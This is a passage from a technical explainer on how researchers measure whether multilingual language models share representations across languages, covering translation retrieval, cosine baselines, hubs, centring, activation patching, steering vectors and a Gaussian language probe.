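A sentence can retrieve its translation even if their states have little in common. Suppose each state has a part shared with the translation and a part specific to that sentence in that language, and all these parts point in random directions. If the shared part makes up a tenth of the squared length, translations have an average cosine of 0.1. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosines of unrelated vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the highest cosine among 1,011 wrong candidates will usually be only about 0.05. P@1 would be above 99 per cent, although nine tenths of each state's squared length is specific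 to one language. mKNN would be close to chance, because the language-specific parts would largely determine each sentence's neighbours.

Real hidden states have a lower effective dimension, which makes accidental matches more common. With 100 effective dimensions, the shared part would need to be a little over half of the squared length to reach the same accuracy. A high P@1 therefore means that the states contain enough shared content to tell these particular sentences apart, but they may still contain a lot of language-specific structure.

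### Raw cosines and the cosine gap

The average cosine similarity between translations, a seemingly simpler measure than retrieval, can be high for reasons unrelated to meaning. Hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated sentences have high cosine similarity.

Suppose every state is the sum of a common part of length 3, which is the same for all sentences in both languages, and a sentence-specific part of length 1 at right angles to it. The sentence-specific parts have a cosine of 0.4 for translations and 0 for unrelated sentences. The full states then have cosines of 9.4/10 = 0.94 for translations and 9/10 = 0.90 for unrelated sentences, so the 0.94 is only informative when compared with the 0.90.

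The cosine gap subtracts this baseline. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, define it as the average cosine of true pairs minus the average over all pairs:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i M_{ii} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}.$$

In the example the gap is about 0.04, but it would be about 0.4 without the common part. The gap therefore corrects for the high baseline but not for how the cone compresses differences. A layer with a narrower cone will have a smaller gap even if the languages share just as much there. P@1 depends only on which cosine is highest, and in this example it is 1 with or without the common part.

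Kargaran and colleagues found signs of this problem in Gemma-1-7B and Llama-1-7B. Across languages, the average cosine between English sentences and their translations correlated at over 0.9 with the average cosine between English sentences and unrelated ones. Raw cosine also predicted accuracy on Belebele, a multilingual reading-comprehension test, less well than the two-way retrieval score did. In Gemma, the correlation with accuracy was 0.77 for raw cosine and 0.93 for the retrieval score.

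### Hubs

A hub is a vector that is close to nearly all the others, such as French 2 in the table. Anisotropy can create hubs. If a vague sentence has a sentence part of length 0.2 instead of 1, its state lies near the middle of the cone and has a cosine of about 0.95 with every unrelated sentence. True translations reach only 0.94, so the vague sentence would be the top result for almost every query.

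Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) lowers the scores of such vectors. Let $r_T(s_i)$ be the average cosine between $s_i$ and its $k$ nearest French vectors, and $r_S(t_j)$ the average cosine between $t_j$ and its $k$ nearest English ones. Then

$$\text{CSLS}(s_i, t_j) = 2M_{ij} - r_T(s_i) - r_S(t_j).$$

Idris and colleagues use $k = 10$, but with only three sentences we can set $k = 3$ and average whole rows and columns. The averages are 0.70 for English 1, 0.60 for French 1 and 0.75 for the hub, French 2. The true pair scores 1.60 − 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.30 and the hub scores 1.64 − 0.70 − 0.75 = 0.19, so English 1 now retrieves its translation. The other two English sentences also retrieve theirs. The query's average is the same for all its candidates, so it doesn't affect which one ranks first, but it makes scores from different queries easier to compare.

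Hubs can also make retrieval much harder in one direction than the other, as in the table. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the short sentences of Tatoeba and found that, for well-resourced languages, searches from English succeeded 24 per cent of the time and searches into English 55 per cent. On FLORES-200 the figures were 90 and 89 per cent. They attribute the difference on Tatoeba to richer representations of English. Hubs among the non-English sentences would produce the same pattern, and repeating the search with CSLS would help test for this. When Huang and colleagues compared the states of feed-forward neurons instead, the two directions were almost equal, at 68 and 65 per cent.

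Kargaran and colleagues argue that their score avoids the problem of hubs because it compares cosines with each other instead of using their raw values. This comparison does prevent a high baseline from inflating the score, but a hub can still outrank a true translation and lower the score, as happens with two of the three pairs in the table.

Adjusting retrieval for how close each sentence is to its neighbours may make little difference when the aim is to compare languages. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) compared plain retrieval with two adjusted versions in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*. In Qwen3-14B, they correlated each language's retrieval score against English with its average score against the other languages. The adjustments changed this correlation by no more than 0.001 for any of the four pooling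 methods with complete results.

### Subtracting each language's average

If French states differ from English ones by a constant offset, it might seem that the offset should ruin retrieval. When all the candidates are French, its effect is more limited. Write an English state as $a + s$, where $a$ is the average English state, and a French one as $b + t_j$, where $b$ is the average French state. If we ignore differences in length, the score of candidate $j$ is

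$$(a + s) \cdot (b + t_j) = s \cdot t_j + a \cdot t_j + s \cdot b + a \cdot b.$$

The last two terms are the same for every candidate, so they do not affect the ranking. The term $a \cdot t_j$ raises the scores of French sentences that happen to point towards the English average. It raises them for every query, which turns those sentences into hubs. Centring each language, as CKA does, leaves only $s \cdot t_j$.

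Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, tested the effect on 3,000 parallel news sentences in Czech, English, French, German, Hindi and Russian. They estimated each language's average vector from separate Wikipedia text. They also trained a classifier to identify which of 73 languages a sentence was in from its vector.

| Model | Retrieval, raw (%) | Retrieval, centred (%) | Language identified, raw (%) | Language identified, centred (%) |
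|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 77.6 | 83.8 | 96.0 | 85.3 |
| XLM-R | 88.3 | 92.3 | 95.0 | 84.6 |

Centring removed more than a quarter of the retrieval errors, so a constant offset partly separated the languages. But the classifier still identified the language about 85 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for guessing. Much of the information about language must therefore be in how the states vary around their average. With older word vectors, which have one fixed vector per word, the classifier did no better than guessing after centring.

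Fitting a linear map between languages on 500 to 3,000 sentence pairs raised retrieval to 98.3 per cent in mBERT and 99.6 per cent in XLM-R. This shows that nearly all the information needed for matching was present but, like a high CKA score, it does not show that the languages share coordinates.

Centred retrieval has a milder form of the same limitation. The researcher has to know each sentence's language to subtract the right average, and the model's later layers may not perform this subtraction. A study should report both raw retrieval, which measures how well the unmodified states match, and centred retrieval, which measures how well they would match without each language's offset.

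### The pool of candidates

Retrieval gets harder as the number of candidates grows. If each wrong candidate had a 0.1 per cent chance of beating the true translation, independently of the others, P@1 would be 91 per cent with 100 sentences, 36 per cent with 1,012 and almost zero with 10,000. The real decline is less steep because some sentences are easy to match in a pool of any size. Still, scores are comparable only for pools of the same size, and pool sizes vary widely between studies. Kargaran and colleagues used the first 100 sentences of FLORES-200, Libovický and colleagues used 3,000 sentences, and Del and Fishel used 10,000 in tests that included XLM-Normformer, a variant of XLM-R.

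The content of the pool matters as much as its size, because a model can score far above chance from the topic alone. A model that recognised only which FLORES article a sentence came from, and guessed among that article's segments, would on average get one segment right per article. With 281 articles and 1,012 segments, its P@1 would be 28 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for random guessing across the whole pool.

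Near-duplicates in the pool lower retrieval scores. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores on Tatoeba to its many similar sentences, which are easy to confuse. If two sentences in the pool are identical, retrieval can't distinguish them by meaning.

Names and numbers make matching easier. If only one sentence in each language contains "Obama" and "2008", those tokens alone can identify the pair, even if the model doesn't represent what the sentences say about him. Libovický and colleagues acknowledge that spotting keywords could be enough for sentence retrieval. As with mKNN, an untrained copy of the model is a useful baseline, and so is matching sentences by their shared character strings. Researchers can also replace the names and numbers, or add wrong candidates that keep them but change the verb.

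Libovický and colleagues also tested a harder task, judging the quality of a machine translation. They compared the cosine between an English sentence and its German machine translation with the amount of editing the translation needed. After centring, the correlation was 0.005 for mBERT and 0.001 for XLM-R. With the linear map, it rose to 0.16 and 0.19. The vectors could pick the right translation out of 3,000 sentences but were almost useless for telling a good translation from a poor one. Both models are older encoders, and the relationship between cosine and editing effort need not be linear, but the contrast suggests that retrieval can succeed on a rough match in meaning.

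### Weak and strong alignment

In most retrieval tests, all the candidates are in one language. *LAReQA* (Roy, Constant and colleagues, 2020) calls the property these tests measure weak alignment, which means that the nearest item in the other language is the most relevant one. Strong alignment requires relevant items in every language to be closer to the query than all irrelevant items, including those in the query's own language. Wu and colleagues define the semantic hub with an inequality that is a form of weak alignment, because their unrelated text is in the same language as the translation.

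A constant offset does much more damage to strong alignment. The dot product of an English query $a + s$ with any English candidate includes the term $a \cdot a$, while its dot product with any French candidate includes $a \cdot b$ instead. If the offsets $a$ and $b$ are far apart, this difference can rank every English sentence above the French translation.

Roy and colleagues tested both kinds of retrieval with versions of mBERT fine-tuned to match 1,190 questions, in 11 languages, to sentences that answer them. Each question had one correct answer per language. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 if all the correct answers rank above all the wrong ones. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could tell English from Chinese vectors.

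| Training pairs | Candidates in the question's language | Candidates in all 11 languages | Language identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language, mixed batches | 0.85 | 0.23 | 99.2 |
| English only | 0.80 | 0.29 | 97.7 |
| Same language, one language per batch | 0.86 | 0.52 | 87.5 |
| Any two languages | 0.79 | 0.66 | 54.0 |

The model with the lowest score on the mixed pool did very well when all the candidates were in the question's language. Training rewarded it for separating each question from the wrong answers in its batch, which were mostly in other languages, so it learned to keep the languages apart. The model trained on question-answer pairs in any two languages had the best score on the mixed pool and the worst on the single-language pools. Centring, which subtracts each language's average, also helps with mixed pools. *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic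 Multilingual Representations* (2024) found that it worked well on LAReQA.

Current language models can show weak alignment while falling far short of strong alignment. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and Carpuat, 2025) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, using a premise with two possible endings, each in English and Italian. Matching English and Italian versions were only slightly closer, with cosines of 0.766 and 0.770, than mismatched versions, with 0.762 and 0.758. The two endings within one language had much higher cosines, 0.938 and 0.984. This is a severe test of strong alignment, because two texts in the same language with the same premise share most of their words.

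### Retrieval scores and task performance

Retrieval has become popular partly because it predicts how well a model performs in a language. Kargaran and colleagues used sentences from FLORES-200 and the Bible to compute the two-way score between English and other languages at each layer of nine models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the results with accuracy on Belebele and on translated versions of two exams. The correlation across languages averaged 0.90 and was higher with FLORES-200 (0.93) than with the Bible (0.88), whose text is older and less consistently aligned.

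Retrieval scores were low in the first layers and rose towards the middle. On a two-dimensional map of Llama-3.1-8B's states, the languages were mixed at layer 13 but more separate at the input and the last layer. Some languages with very little training data still formed separate clusters at layer 13, and these had the lowest retrieval scores.

A comparison of alignment between models can depend on how their layer scores are combined. Averaged over 116 languages, the scores at the best layer were 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.77 for the 70-billion-parameter version. If we average over all layers instead, the two models are nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.41.

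The results also depend on how token states are pooled. Kargaran and colleagues recommend the same position-weighted average as NeuronXA. They warn against relying on the last token with Bible verses, because a model that has memorised a verse may use that token's state mainly to predict the next word. In one large training collection, exact Bible sentences appeared in 92 times as many documents as FLORES sentences. Huang and colleagues found that the last token gave the weakest results even on FLORES-200. Across their nine models, the two-way score had an average correlation with Belebele accuracy of 0.92 with a plain average, 0.85 with a weighted average and 0.68 with the last token.

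Another approach places each sentence in a prompt that asks for its meaning in one word. Al Ali and colleagues point out that if the prompt is in English, every vector also reflects the model's alignment with English. They propose a prompt in the language under test that gives five descriptions of things, each with the thing's name, and then the sentence. The vector is the model's hidden state at the point where it would name what the sentence describes.

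As with the neuron-based score, differences in the amount of training text could explain these correlations. Ravisankar and colleagues partly tested this by dividing 81 languages into high-resource and low-resource groups. The correlation between a two-way retrieval score and Belebele accuracy was 0.83 across all the languages, 0.72 within the high-resource group and 0.87 within the low-resource group. The broad difference between the groups therefore does not explain the correlation, although the amount of training text still varies within each group.

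Retrieval in the middle layers also predicts how well a skill learned in one language carries over to others. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports this for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Fine-tuning on a task left the alignment between languages unchanged, even when the training data was multilingual.

### English as the reference language

Most of these studies measure alignment with English, and some justify this with the pivot hypothesis. Al Ali and colleagues tried to test that hypothesis with translation between 44 languages, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B. They reasoned that if a model translates Czech into Hindi through English, the quality should depend more on how well each language aligns with English than on how well the two align with each other.

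They measured translation quality by how much the source sentence raised the probability of the translation, and looked for the weighted combination of the three alignment scores that best predicted quality. The direct score received no weight in the base versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and 8 and 12 per cent in the instruction-tuned versions. For seven pairs of closely related languages, however, it received at least 84 per cent. It also received most of the weight in both Gemma models when the researchers used a conventional measure of translation quality, which did not allow them to include the alignment between English and the target language.

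A common code could also produce the main result, which the team regards as evidence for an English pivot. Suppose every language maps to the same code, with more error for languages that have less training text. English has the least error, so comparing Czech or Hindi with English gives the cleanest estimate of how well the model represents that language. Comparing Czech with Hindi mixes the errors of both. The English scores would then be better predictors even without an English step. The team's data are compatible with this explanation, because a language's alignment with English correlated closely with its average alignment with other languages, at 0.95 for retrieval with weighted pooling in Qwen3-14B.

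The scores come from whichever layer aligned best, so they also do not show where in these models the languages come together.

### Alignment on single questions

If shared representations help a model answer questions, the model should be more likely to answer a question correctly when the question is well aligned with its English version. Ravisankar and colleagues tested this within each language, which removes the effect of differences in training data between languages. They took questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in English and divided them by whether it also answered the translated version correctly. A question counted as aligned if each combination of text and answer option was closer to its own translation than to a translation with a different option. The wrong candidates are therefore very similar to the right one, but with only two options a question can easily pass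 by chance.

On Belebele, correctly answered questions were aligned more often than incorrectly answered ones in 75 of 81 languages. In Chinese, the difference was 13 percentage points. There was no clear difference on two other tests, which asked for the right ending to a story or the cause or effect of an event. The researchers suggest that reading comprehension depends more on matching meanings, and the other tests more on reasoning. However, they did not control for difficulty or length, and harder or longer questions might be both less aligned and more often answered wrong.

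Across languages, alignment with English also correlated more strongly with the quality of translation out of English (0.87) than into English (0.68). The model's strong English may partly make up for poor alignment when it translates into English.

Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that alignment is necessary but not sufficient for success. Their results support the claim that it is not sufficient better than the claim that it is necessary. The model answered many aligned questions incorrectly, but on the story and cause-and-effect tests it also answered correctly whether or not a question was aligned. On the cause-and-effect test, almost no question in any language met a stricter criterion, which also required translations to be closer together than the two options within one language, so meeting that criterion cannot be necessary for a correct answer. However, the researchers measured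 alignment only at the last token, and the model may match meanings across languages at earlier positions.

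## Checking a reading by changing the model's internal states

To test whether later layers use the information that a lens reading or similarity score detects, researchers change one of the model's internal states during a run and see whether the output changes. Neither measurement shows this by itself.

The parts of a model that respond most similarly across languages are not necessarily the parts that drive its answers. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ranked the attention heads (the units that work in parallel within each attention step) of four Llama and Qwen models in two ways. For one ranking, they copied each head's output from a prompt with a clear task into a prompt with scrambled examples and measured how much this helped the model answer. For the other, they measured how consistently each head grouped prompts by their underlying relation, such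 as "opposite of", whether the prompts were in English, in another language or in multiple-choice form. The top five heads in the two rankings never overlapped, and the top 20 shared at most four.

The consistent heads still had some influence. In one test, Llama-3.1-70B gave *sweet*, the English opposite of *salty*, a probability of only 2 per cent because the prompt also suggested translating into French. Adding the consistent heads' output from French prompts about opposites raised the probability of *sweet* by 54 percentage points. Adding the influential heads' output from the same prompts instead made the beginnings of French words more likely, such as "dou" for *doux*. But across tasks, the influential heads had the larger effect when the prompts matched in form and language.

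### How a patch works

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model, the donor, into another, the recipient. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used it on Llama-2-7B with translation prompts like the one for *fleur*:

1. Run the donor prompt, which asks for the Italian translation of German *Buch* ("book"), and store the hidden states.
2. Choose a layer $j$ and a position, such as the quotation mark that opens the missing answer.
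3. Run the recipient prompt, which asks for the Chinese translation of French *citron* ("lemon"), as far as layer $j$. Replace the state at the chosen position with the donor's: $h^{(j)}(\text{recipient}) \leftarrow h^{(j)}(\text{donor})$.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the probabilities of the possible answers.
5. Repeat this for every layer and for many pairs of prompts.

The prompts differ in both concept and output language, so the answer shows which of the two came from the donor. The last column gives the layers at which each answer dominated, based on 200 prompt pairs.

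| Answer | Concept | Output language | Patched layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 柠檬 | recipient | recipient | 0–11 |
| *limone* | recipient | donor | 12–16 |
| *libro* | donor | donor | from about 16 |
| 书 | donor | recipient | none |

The patch replaces one vector and leaves every other position unchanged, so later layers can still use information from *citron*. This explains why patching at layers 12 to 16 produces *limone*. The donor's state at those layers already specifies Italian but does not yet contain the concept of a book, so the later layers get the concept of lemon from the recipient's prompt.

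An unchanged answer could mean that the donor's state at layers 0 to 11 contains nothing about the task or that it contains the same information as the recipient's. As a control, Dumas and colleagues took donor states from prompts that mixed languages and words at random, so there was no translation to infer. Patching these in at layers 0 to 11 did not impair the translation either. In the smallest Llama-2, then, the word's meaning has not yet reached the quotation mark in those layers, which a blank lens reading alone could not establish.

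Changes in the model's answers also need controls. A donor with different content shows whether the effect depends on the content, and a donor in another language shows whether it depends on the donor being in English. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) uses random English captions for the first check and French captions for the second.

### Averaging a concept over five languages

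Dumas and colleagues patched a different position to get 书, the donor's concept in the recipient's language. They replaced the states at the last token of *citron* with those from the last token of *Buch*, at layer $j$ and every layer after it. The model gave 书 a high probability when the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier, so the concept and the output language can vary separately.

This result does not show that the concept has the same form in every language, because the model might have separate machinery for translating German into Chinese. The researchers therefore averaged the states for one concept over five donor prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and five different output languages. If each state is the sum of a shared concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$, then

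$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}.$$

Averaging across languages preserves the full concept and blurs only the language parts. The average raised the probability of 书 above the level for a single donor. If each language had its own form of the concept, the probability should have fallen, because the average would be a mixture that no translation mechanism is built to handle. Averaging over five sets of examples for the same language pair did not raise the probability, so the improvement depended on having different languages. The same improvement appeared in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B.

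The main experiment is slightly weakened because Chinese was both the recipient's output language and one of the five input languages, so the average included a state for the Chinese word itself. A later experiment avoids this problem by averaging states from donor prompts that contained no French and patching them into prompts that asked for a definition in French. The resulting definitions were about as similar to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when prompted normally.

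Schut and colleagues obtained a compatible result by blending the internal states from prompts that asked for the same fact, such as the capital of Canada, in two languages. Accuracy generally stayed between the accuracy levels for the two individual languages, although the models tended to answer in English.

The averaging experiment is strong evidence against separate machinery for each language pair. But like the closeness of translations, it cannot distinguish a common code from an English pivot, because the patch would work just as well if the model had already converted all five words into the English "book".

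The order in which language and concept appear in a model's internal state may depend on the task. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) patched the last position of prompts that ask for a fact. In the multilingual model XGLM, the state at that position first specified the relation, such as "capital of", then the language, and then the answer. Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order they found in translation, where the language comes before the concept. But in XGLM the answer also comes after the language, so the two studies may disagree less than that description suggests.

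### Steering with English vectors

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state and keeps the rest of the state. Schut and colleagues used it to make four models write about a chosen topic in a chosen language. For each of 72 words, they had ten sentences in each of five languages. They took the average state for sentences containing the word, subtracted the average for a contrasting set, and added the resulting topic vector $v$ while the model continued a neutral opening:

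$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v.$$

They set $\gamma$ to 5 and used another vector to encourage the model to write in the intended language. An attempt succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and did not collapse into repetition or nonsense.

Topic vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. Schut and colleagues treat this as evidence against a universal concept space, in which vectors from every language should work equally well.

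The argument assumes that ten sentences give an equally accurate topic vector in every language. Suppose there is a language-neutral concept vector of length 1, and each language's sentences yield that vector plus an error in a random direction. If the error has length 0.5 in English and 1 in Dutch, the English vector has a cosine of about 0.89 with the true concept, and the Dutch vector about 0.71. The English vector would then steer Dutch text better than the Dutch vector would, even though the concept belongs to neither language.

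English vectors may be cleaner because the models saw more English in training and their tokenisers split English words less. The test words averaged 1.39 tokens in English and 2.09 in Dutch for Llama-3.1, and 1.31 in English and 3.52 in Mandarin for Mixtral. The choice of layer also mattered least for English vectors, which either explanation could account for. A longer vector also gives a stronger push at the same $\gamma$.

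Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine of about 0.8. If the vectors have equal length and their unshared parts are independent, the shared part makes up 80 per cent of the squared length. The remaining fifth could represent language or error from using only ten sentences. Comparing two vectors built from separate sets of English sentences would help distinguish the two. If their cosine is also about 0.8, the differences between languages may be mostly error. A fairer steering test would also give all the vectors the same length.

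Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, compared a vector for positive and negative sentiment built from English words with one built from word lists in 11 languages. In Gemma-3-4B, the multilingual vector raised the success rate from 54.7 to 60.7 per cent for Basque and from 54.6 to 58.9 per cent for Hausa. In Qwen-3-4B, it lowered the rate for Chinese from 53.4 to 48.0 per cent. If the models handled sentiment only in English, adding ten languages should have diluted the vector, so the Basque and Hausa results fit better with a direction shared across languages. But the multilingual lists included Basque and Hausa words, which may account for part of the gain.

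Any steering experiment also needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length, because adding any large vector can alter the output. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered Qwen-3.5-2B from English towards Chinese at layer 18. The share of Chinese characters in the output reached 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random vector of the same length. The difference can be much smaller when the measure is accuracy. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), steering with a language's own vector gave an average accuracy of 65.87 per cent, compared with 62.43 per cent for random vectors.

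### Four donors in Gemma-3

Qian and Scherrer used several kinds of donor run to separate information about language from information about content. They selected sentences that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Chinese into English but badly from Chinese into Norwegian Nynorsk. The good translation was the donor run and the bad one was the recipient. They patched the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, the colon after the name of the target language, one layer at a time. The model then generated the whole translation without further patching.

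The table covers six pairs of translation directions, with 980 sentences in all. In each pair, only the donor's target language was English. The gains are in chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how much the output's characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation, here the English one.

| Donor | State used | Gain, layer 15 | Gain, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
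| Shuffled | different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | average of all donor states | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference | average donor state minus average recipient state, added to the recipient's own | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Text in Nynorsk or Chinese overlaps little with an English reference, so these jumps mostly reflect a switch to English. Between 68 and 94 per cent of the outputs were in English, depending on the pair of directions. Adding the same vector to every prompt had the full effect, so the switch does not depend on content.

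Content made a difference one layer later, at layer 17, where the matched donor's gain was 36.1 and the shuffled donor's was 31.8. Seven other pairs of directions had the same target language for donor and recipient, so the patch could change only the content. In these pairs, the matched donor improved translations by 1.8 points at layer 17, and the shuffled donor made them 2.4 points worse. The gap between the two was only 0.4 points at layer 16.

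The researchers also tested reading comprehension, using questions that the model answers correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Patching in the matched state gave an accuracy of 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, accuracy never rose much above 0.25, the level expected from guessing among four options. This is limited evidence about meaning, because the right answer has the same letter in both languages, so a state that contained only that letter would raise accuracy just as much.

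When the donor's target was a language other than English, the output switched less often, and usually only at layers 22 to 24. The donor's language appeared in 44 per cent of outputs when a Chinese-target state replaced a Khmer-target one, but in only 12 per cent for Swedish and Nynorsk and 8 per cent for Russian and Ukrainian.

The states for the closely related languages also contain information that has no visible effect. Qian and Scherrer used a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91 to 95 per cent of the difference between Swedish-target and Nynorsk-target states, and between Russian-target and Ukrainian-target states. But adding or removing the relevant features did not change the output language.

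The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The separation is least clear in Llama, where the switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already had a small but significant advantage at layer 13. The last column is the least certain because it comes from the closely related languages, where few outputs switched.

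These results do not fully agree with those of Dumas and colleagues, who could transfer Italian as the output language from layer 12 of Llama-2-7B, but the concept only from later layers. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Dumas and colleagues scored only the first token of a one-word answer, whereas Qian and Scherrer required the model to write much of a sentence in the new language while its prompt still named the old one.

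### An English default and the pivot hypothesis

Qian and Scherrer interpret the switch at layers 15 and 16 as an English default, which the model later replaces with the requested language. The patches alone cannot establish this, because the donor prompts all asked for English.

The difference donor suggests that any default towards English is stronger in some runs than in others. If every run contained the same English signal at layer 16, subtracting the average recipient state would cancel it, and adding the remainder could not switch the output to English. The model must therefore already distinguish prompts for English output from other prompts at that layer. All the runs could still lean towards English to some degree.

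Logit-lens readings provide more direct evidence of a default. In translation from English into Nynorsk, the total probability of English function words rose from 0.012 to 0.47 between layers 16 and 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. In translation from English into Russian, the total probability of Cyrillic tokens was at most 0.10 up to layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33, which agrees well with the patching results for specific targets. But English was the source language in both translations, so some of the English may come from the sentence being translated. The same readings for translation from Chinese into Nynorsk would be more convincing.

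Srivastav also found that removing the direction that separates English from Chinese at the last layer of Qwen-3.5-2B shifted answers to Chinese prompts strongly towards English. The share of Chinese characters in those answers fell from 0.89 to 0.18. Removing the direction at early or middle layers had no such effect. But the direction came from comparing Chinese with English, so English was the obvious alternative. Removing a direction that separates Chinese from Spanish would better test whether English is the general fallback.

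Even if the default is real, it is not a translation of the sentence into English, because the signal at layer 16 is the same for every sentence and a translation would depend on the content. The default could still create the English phase that appears in the lens output. In the earlier two-coordinate example, *flower* has the row (1, −1) and 花 has the row (0.6, 1). Suppose a default first moves the state to (0, −1), and a language-neutral concept then adds (4, 0). The state becomes (4, −1), which gives logits of 5 for *flower* and 1.4 for 花. If a later layer adds (0, 3) for Chinese, the logits become 2 and 4.4. The lens output is English and then Chinese, although the concept never took an English form.

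The model could still be pivoting through English, because the content that becomes available at layer 17 might already have taken an English form at the positions of the source words. When donor and recipient had the same target language but different source languages, content from one source language improved translation from another. This suggests that the content no longer depends much on its source language, though its form could be either neutral or English.

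### Failed patches, abnormal states and easy words

Most of these experiments change one position at a time. If the same information is available at two positions, replacing only one may change nothing, so a failed patch is weak evidence that the state lacked the information. In the Swedish and Nynorsk experiment, patching from even the matched donor switched only 6 or 7 per cent of outputs at the layers where the languages were clearly distinguishable. The recipient's prompt still contained the word "Nynorsk", and later layers could read it again.

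Qian and Scherrer chose recipient sentences that the model translated badly. This may have made the successful patches look stronger, because a run with a weak representation of its target language may be easier to overwrite. They suspect this for Kashmiri, which almost any donor could replace with another language. Repeating the patches on sentences the model translates well would show how hard the target language is to overwrite when the model is competent in it.

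Interventions can also produce states that never occur in normal use. Averaging shortens vectors: if five states have the same length and a cosine of 0.5 with one another, their average is only 77 per cent as long. Qian and Scherrer therefore restored their mean donor to normal length. In steering, the added vector can be larger than the state itself. Laurent and colleagues measured a steering signal of about 5,000 in Gemma-3-4B, where Javanese states typically have a length of about 2,000, and the text became incoherent at full strength. Srivastav could easily force Chinese output at the last layer of Qwen-3.5-2B, but strong pushes there made the text repetitive. A high share of output in the target language therefore means little unless the text is also fluent.

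The evidence for shared concepts comes mainly from easy words. Dumas and colleagues used picturable things from a list of basic English vocabulary, such as books and lemons, which have close counterparts in most languages. They point out that they did not test words like German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. Words with meanings that English combines into one word would be especially useful for testing whether a model pivots through English. A researcher could average the states for German *kennen*, Spanish *conocer* and Italian *conoscere*, all used for knowing a person, and patch the result into a French translation prompt. If the model reliably produced *connaître* rather than *savoir*, and did the reverse with states averaged from *wissen*, *saber* and *sapere*, the averaged states would have to preserve a distinction that the English word *know* does not make.

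## When the tools disagree about the same model

Interventions take a lot of work and can fail for reasons unrelated to whether representations are shared, so most claims about shared representations rest on a lens or a similarity score. Researchers who applied these tools to the same model have sometimes reached opposite conclusions. Four of these conflicts had different causes, and only one came from using the wrong tool.

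### Three probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit and colleagues applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a geometric language probe to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The probe labels each state with the language whose typical hidden states are most similar to it, without decoding any tokens. In one comparison, the researchers gave the models exam questions in ten languages other than English and took hidden states from the middle of each question. They then generated short continuations from each layer's lens readings and ran a language identifier on them.

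The raw logit lens gave English much more probability than the geometric probe did. Like the tuned lens, the geometric probe favoured the language of the question. The gap was widest in the third quarter of the layers and in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1, where the logit lens still showed a lot of English. Taken alone, the logit lens results would suggest an English pivot in Llama-3.1 that the geometric results would not.

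### How the geometric probe works

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, introduced the probe to avoid the problems of the logit lens, which are severe in BLOOM, one of the two models they studied. The other was mGPT, a model for 61 languages. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the same 100 sentences in each of nine languages through the model. At every layer, average the states of each word's tokens to get one vector per word.
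2. Reduce the number of coordinates with principal component analysis, keeping 98 per cent of the variance.
3. Fit a Gaussian distribution to each language's vectors. It has a centre $\mu_\ell$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction.
4. For a state $h$, compute the probability of each language $\ell$, treating all languages as equally likely beforehand:

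$$P(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{k} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of the Gaussian at $h$. Suppose that states have one coordinate, and that the centres are 0 for English, 2 for French and −3 for Hindi. The standard deviation is 1 for English and French but 4 for Hindi. A state at 1.5 then has a probability of 66 per cent for French, 24 per cent for English and 10 per cent for Hindi. But a state at 5 has a probability of 75 per cent for Hindi, although it is 8 away from the Hindi centre and only 3 from the French one. A language with widely spread states therefore tends to get a high probability for unusual states from every other language.

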